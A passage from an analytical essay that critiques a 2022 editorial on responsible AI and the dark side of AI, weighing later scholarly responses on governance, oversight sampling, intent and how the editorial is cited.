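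Heavy governance can also slow a company down, and it favours large firms that can afford compliance departments. Obwegeser and colleagues accept these drawbacks and suggest matching the amount of review to the possible harm. That seems sensible, but it requires someone to estimate the harm in advance, which is the problem the 2022 editorial was meant to solve.

### Starting with the system

Mikalef and Conboy went further in a May 2025 editorial in the same journal, written with Alexander Benlian and Monideepa Tarafdar, whose earlier work on the dark side of IT informed the 2022 editorial. Its title is *Responsible AI starts with the artifact*, and the "artifact" is the technical system itself. Mikalef, Benlian and colleagues (2025) object to a "principles-first approach", in which researchers choose the principles and then expect AI systems to conform to them. They argue that current AI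 systems are inscrutable and learn and act autonomously, and that these traits are "antithetical" to some of the principles.

Such conflicts could arise over transparency, testing and human oversight. Transparency requires giving the reasons behind a decision, but a large neural network computes its output from billions of numbers that don't correspond to reasons a person would recognise. A test in January is weak evidence of how a system will behave in March if it has retrained itself in between. And an agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own is useful because nobody has to approve each one, but this also makes it difficult for a human to oversee.

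The 2022 editorial listed the complexity of networks and the constant updating of algorithms among the challenges for explainable AI, but treated them as difficulties for researchers to work through. By 2025 they had become a reason to doubt the whole approach. If the 2025 argument is right, it counts against the 2022 agenda, which worked down from eight principles.

But we can't determine what is acceptable from a system's properties alone. An inscrutable model does little harm when it recommends films, but an identical model may do a great deal when it stops someone's benefits. The cases differ in how the decision affects the person and what that person is owed. To judge that, we need a norm, such as the rule that a government must give reasons when it takes away someone's income. Knowing how a system works still helps people see which norms are at risk and which safeguards are feasible.

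Other researchers start from the technology but return to the same kind of principles. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), for example, argues that static guidelines and checklists are increasingly insufficient for systems that adapt and act on their own, and proposes studying how AI agents behave. It then judges the agents by safety, interpretability and accountability, which are similar to principles in the 2022 editorial.

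Rivera, Abhari and Xiao (2025), in *Responsible AI Design*, also reject the idea that the right system attributes are enough to make AI responsible. They developed a theory from the perspective of AI designers, in which authenticity, control and transparency connect design decisions to responsible results. They are equally doubtful that minimising harm is enough, which also challenges the dark-side lens.

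Robodebt is also a problem for the artifact-first view, because it was neither inscrutable nor able to learn. Autonomy is the only listed trait that mattered, but it doesn't explain why officials let the scheme continue after so many rulings against it.

The two approaches work better together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "legibility" for AI agents. It starts from the fact that agents' decisions are more complex and harder to understand than those of conventional AI systems, and adds the norm that users and other affected people should be able to understand them. Under this principle, developers should build interfaces that let reviewers understand an agent's plans and choice of tools. Deployers should decide which consequential decisions the system flags to users as they happen.

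This is much more specific than "transparency", and it specifies who has to do what. Deployers still have to choose how consequential a decision must be before the system flags it, and they won't find that threshold by studying the agent.

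## Three assumptions about the dark side, and how scholars responded

Researchers can use the eight principles to decide which harms to look for. Later in the editorial, Mikalef and colleagues ask whether their field understands harm correctly. In reviewing the field's literature, they found much on particular harms but little on the concept of harm, so they borrowed a method from management research called problematisation, in which researchers find and question beliefs that most papers in a field share. They identify three such beliefs: that the dark side is abnormal, that it is known, and that it is timeless.

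### Harm in ordinary cases

One assumption is that the dark side of AI is abnormal, so it consists of unusual cases, such as a diagnostic system missing a rare form of a disease or one user in a thousand finding a perverse use for a product. Mikalef and colleagues object that AI can also do harm by making people conform. A system that learns from past decisions may learn a narrow standard of what is acceptable and reject unusual but valuable ideas.

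Suppose a research funder uses a model to score proposals by how closely they resemble projects that succeeded. The funder rejects the unusual ones, so nobody carries them out, and the next version of the model has no record of an unusual project succeeding. The funder could test for this by paying for a few randomly chosen low-scoring proposals and seeing how they turn out. Mikalef and colleagues don't suggest such a test or give an example of an idea lost this way, so their claim is still only a plausible hypothesis.

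They also don't explain when conformity is bad. Tax software should give identical bills to two people with identical returns. Conformity does harm when a system ignores a difference that should matter, and deciding which differences matter requires knowledge of the work involved.

The editorial isn't quite consistent about outliers. Its introduction criticizes researchers for neglecting them, while this later part criticizes dark-side researchers for concentrating on them. Both criticisms could be right, since the first seems to be about mainstream research. But a researcher who followed both would have to study every case, ordinary or exceptional.

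### Checking only the exceptions

The objection is more useful when Mikalef and colleagues apply it to human oversight. Usually, software makes the everyday decisions and people check any that look odd. But Mikalef and colleagues argue that the real damage occurs when many or all decisions share a fault, as in Robodebt, where the rule itself was wrong.

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims a month and its software underpays every one by 5%. Staff review the 100 payments that differ most from the rest. The fault doesn't make any payment stand out, because it lowers them all together. Staff could still find it in the 100 payments they review, but they would have to recalculate those payments from the original documents. Someone whose task is to explain why a payment looks odd probably won't do that.

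The agency could instead have staff recalculate 100 payments chosen at random. How well that works depends on how common the fault is.

| Share of payments with the fault | Chance that a random 100 include at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 0.1% | About 10% |

A random check catches common faults but usually misses rare ones. A search for odd cases may work better for those, so an organisation needs both. Neither will help if staff apply the same faulty rule by hand, because they will get the same wrong answer.

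Mikalef and colleagues also warn against designing oversight to remove deviant decisions automatically, since some of them may be good. A model might correctly identify a safe borrower whom every other bank has refused. The argument is reasonable for a small loan but poor for a drug dose ten times the usual size, which a nurse should stop before asking questions.

### Harms without a label

The second assumption is that researchers already know what the dark side contains. In information systems research, the term usually refers to familiar problems such as addiction, technostress, privacy problems and fake news, or, for AI, such as bias and inequality. Mikalef and colleagues reply that almost any topic in AI could be a source of harm, and that researchers may overlook harms that don't fit a label.

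They are probably right, but their own agenda has the same limitation, because the eight principles are labels too. And if almost every topic may be dark, the term doesn't help a researcher choose one.

Mikalef and colleagues want overseers to scan for "unknown and unprecedented AI decisions", but they don't say how. Searching for unprecedented decisions means searching for abnormal ones, so it would miss the faults that their first objection is about.

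Watching what happens to people might work better than watching what the software decides. An agency could read a sample of complaints without first sorting them into categories, count appeals, and ask people who stopped using a service why they left. None of this requires naming the harm beforehand. But a wide search produces false alarms. If an analyst compares 200 outcomes before and after a launch, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 10 will seem to have changed even if nothing has. The analyst would have to check each apparent harm again with new data.

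Organisations can also ask people who know other settings about harms. Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* describes a workshop whose participants identified harms that technologists had largely overlooked, including harms from systems used in child protective services and damage to the natural environment. A workshop like this is cheap and can reveal unexpected harms, but its findings depend on who attends, and it can't measure how common a harm is.

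### Critical realism and the betting shops

Wheaton and Kreps (2023), in *Towards a critical realist approach to the dark side of digital transformation*, accept the editorial's argument and propose critical realism as a philosophy to go with it. Critical realism holds that the events we observe come from underlying mechanisms, which exist whether or not we notice them, and that researchers should work back from the events to the mechanisms. One of their examples is tenancy, which a researcher could not understand by studying landlords and tenants separately, because it consists of the relationship between them.

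Wheaton and Kreps apply the idea to Britain's betting shops as the industry moved towards digital platforms. Customers may welcome new ways to bet and easier access, but Wheaton and Kreps argue that platform gambling is so productive for operators that it leads to the continuous exploitation of both staff and customers. A researcher who set out to measure addiction would have found some of the harm to customers but could easily have missed the harm to staff.

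This is a good example of what the editorial asked for, though it has weaknesses. Nobody can observe the mechanism directly, so two researchers could study the same shops and infer different mechanisms. "Exploitation" is also a label, and a much older one than "technostress". By the reply's own account, critical realism produces findings that explain events but do not predict them, whereas Mikalef and colleagues wanted to recognise harm before it happens. The reply is also not entirely independent, since one of its two authors worked at the University of Galway, as Conboy does.

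Wheaton and Kreps searched for critical realist studies of the dark side published since 2013 and found only five. In one, employees broke their employer's IT rules partly to do their jobs, so the same behaviour could look like misuse or like dedication. The search used established labels such as "addiction", "cyberbullying" and "technostress", which Wheaton and Kreps think are too narrow, so it would probably have missed a study of a harm without an established name.

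### Harm and time

The third assumption is that a harm is equally dark whenever it occurs. Mikalef and colleagues reply that society's judgement changes. They link the recent scrutiny of biased AI to the #MeToo movement and a growing awareness of discrimination, and add that technology had been discriminatory for many years before that. But in this example people noticed an old harm, which was no less dark before they noticed it. Someone whom a biased system rejected for a job in 2005 still didn't get the job. The example does suggest that today's list of harms is incomplete, which was the second objection.

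Their other, more original argument is about the moment of use. Researchers often discuss whether it is ethical to use AI in medical diagnosis. Mikalef and colleagues think the answer must depend partly on how many seconds or minutes a surgeon spends assessing the AI's recommendation, and on whether the surgeon is at the start or end of a 24-hour shift.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI gives a wrong recommendation for 5 patients in every 100, and the surgeon never overrules a correct one. A rested surgeon with enough time catches four of the five errors, so one patient gets the wrong treatment. At the end of the shift, the same surgeon catches only one error, so four patients get the wrong treatment. The software is the same in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

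The tired surgeon may still be right to use the AI. If the surgeon would have made 10 mistakes without it, patients are safer with it, and most of the blame belongs to whoever scheduled a 24-hour shift. Time spent is also an imperfect measure of care, since an expert may check a scan properly in ten seconds.

Researchers could study this fairly easily by having a hospital's software record how long each recommendation stayed on the screen and how far into a shift the surgeon was, then comparing those records with the errors. Mikalef and colleagues say such questions are rarely studied, and they make a similar point about bias early and late in a career. McCarthy and Busch later recommended methods that would help, though they had problematic technology use in mind. One uses the activity data that a device's operating system records. Another is ecological momentary assessment, in which people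 answer short questions during the day, so researchers don't have to rely on what participants remember later.

### "Dark matter" and the question of intent

Other scholars object to the word "side". Masiero (2024), in *Dark side of IT*, calls the expression potentially misleading. As McCarthy and Busch explain the argument, "dark side" can imply that harm is a peripheral or unintended result of technology designed for good purposes. Masiero prefers "dark matter", because designers can build harm into a system intentionally.

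The editorial anticipates part of this. Its first objection is to the idea that harm is confined to a small area, and its introduction mentions both intended and unintended effects. Under robustness and safety, Mikalef and colleagues also discuss deliberate attacks, such as data poisoning. But Masiero is concerned with the people who design a system rather than those who interfere with it.

Mikalef and colleagues write in their discussion of societal well-being that in most prominent cases of severe harm from AI there is "typically no intent" to cause it. They don't count the cases or say how they established what anyone intended. Outsiders can seldom check people's intentions, as the late discovery of deception over Robodebt showed.

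Much of the disagreement comes from treating intent as a yes-or-no question. Benbya and colleagues distinguish unintended consequences from unanticipated ones, because people may foresee a harm and accept it to get something they want. A betting company might not want any customer to lose their savings, but it might know that some will and keep the design because it is profitable. The company could truthfully say it didn't intend the harm, but this would be a poor defence. "Dark matter" describes this case better than "dark side", although the company intended the design and only tolerated the harm.

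McCarthy and Busch want researchers to examine the technology itself, partly to learn whether its developers had benevolent or malevolent intentions. Intentions will often be difficult to infer this way. If customers can't find the button that cancels a subscription, the cause might be greed, carelessness or a designer who copied a competitor. Internal records would be better evidence, especially if they showed that the company had tested a clearer button and rejected it because fewer customers stayed.

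Some dark-side researchers have begun to study deliberate harm alongside accidental harm. Qahri-Saremi, Turel and colleagues describe a conference track that merges a series on the dark side with a newer one on cybercrime. The older series ran from 2018 to 2025 and covered adverse and unintended consequences, while the newer one covered malicious and criminal activity. A lawful product whose maker knowingly profits from harming its users doesn't fit either description very well.

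### Still mostly after the fact

Benbya and colleagues found little sign that more researchers are now looking for harm in advance, as we would expect if the editorial had changed how the field works. They searched the titles and abstracts of articles in the field's leading journals, up to November 2024, for nine phrases such as "unintended consequences" and "unexpected outcomes".

Benbya and colleagues say the search produced 72 papers. Of these, 31 weren't about the unintended consequences of IT, 28 reported such consequences as a supplementary finding, and 15 made them the main topic. Those numbers add up to 74, so they may have counted two papers twice, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. Either way, unintended consequences were the main topic of about a fifth of the papers.

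Their choice of phrases matters more, because they did not search for "dark side". The special issue's study of the Danish health database has those words in its title but is not among the 15. The search therefore underestimates how much the field has written about harm. It also covers the journals' whole history, so it can't show whether research changed after 2022.

Benbya and colleagues complain that most of the papers describe isolated events and don't say by whom or for whom the result was unintended. They are also inconsistent in their own terms, first defining unintended consequences as neither intended nor anticipated and only later explaining why intention and anticipation should be kept apart. They also say that papers use "dark side" and "unintended consequences" interchangeably, citing the special issue's review of people analytics, which Strich co-wrote.

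Benbya and colleagues recommend that practitioners involve people whom a system affects indirectly, plan for different scenarios, and keep a list of ethical concerns that staff review regularly. They also recommend keeping a record of past problems, which would give an organisation some basis for anticipating new ones. This advice is more practical than anything in the editorial about scanning for harm, but Benbya and colleagues don't test whether it works. They also say they offer researchers 22 guiding questions, but their table contains 20 because the numbering skips 14 and 21.

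### How other papers cite the editorial

The University of Galway lists 308 citations for the 2022 editorial in Scopus, a database of academic papers. It lists 82 for *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Information Systems* (Dennehy, Griva and colleagues, 2023), another guest editorial on responsible AI, and 402 for *Responsible artificial intelligence governance*, the later review that Mikalef and Conboy co-wrote. *Responsible AI starts with the artifact*, the editorial that criticises the principles-first approach, has only 4, but it came out in 2025.

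Papers cite the editorial for different purposes, which a citation count doesn't show. Wheaton and Kreps use its argument about the three assumptions and try to build on it. Vassilakopoulou and colleagues cite it as background in a list of academic work on responsible AI, and again when they remark that scholars define responsible AI "somewhat recursively", by the principles it is supposed to consist of.

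In *Responsible AI: The Good, the Bad, the AI*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) call the editorial "a comprehensive framework" for understanding AI's dark side and say they extend it, though Mikalef and colleagues call their own agenda "by no means exhaustive". The risks Jafari and colleagues then discuss, such as bias, lack of transparency and unclear accountability, are mostly covered by the editorial's eight principles, and that discussion doesn't address the three assumptions. They do write that incidents like Amazon's recruiting tool are not isolated anomalies, which is close to the editorial's first objection, but they don't cite the editorial for this.

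Some of the work closest to the editorial doesn't cite it. McCarthy and Busch urge researchers to challenge the assumptions behind dark-side research, as the editorial had done two years earlier. Benbya and colleagues cite three of the special issue's papers but not the editorial that introduces them. These few examples can't show how most of the 308 papers use the editorial. Finding out would require reading a random sample of them and recording which ones mention the three assumptions.
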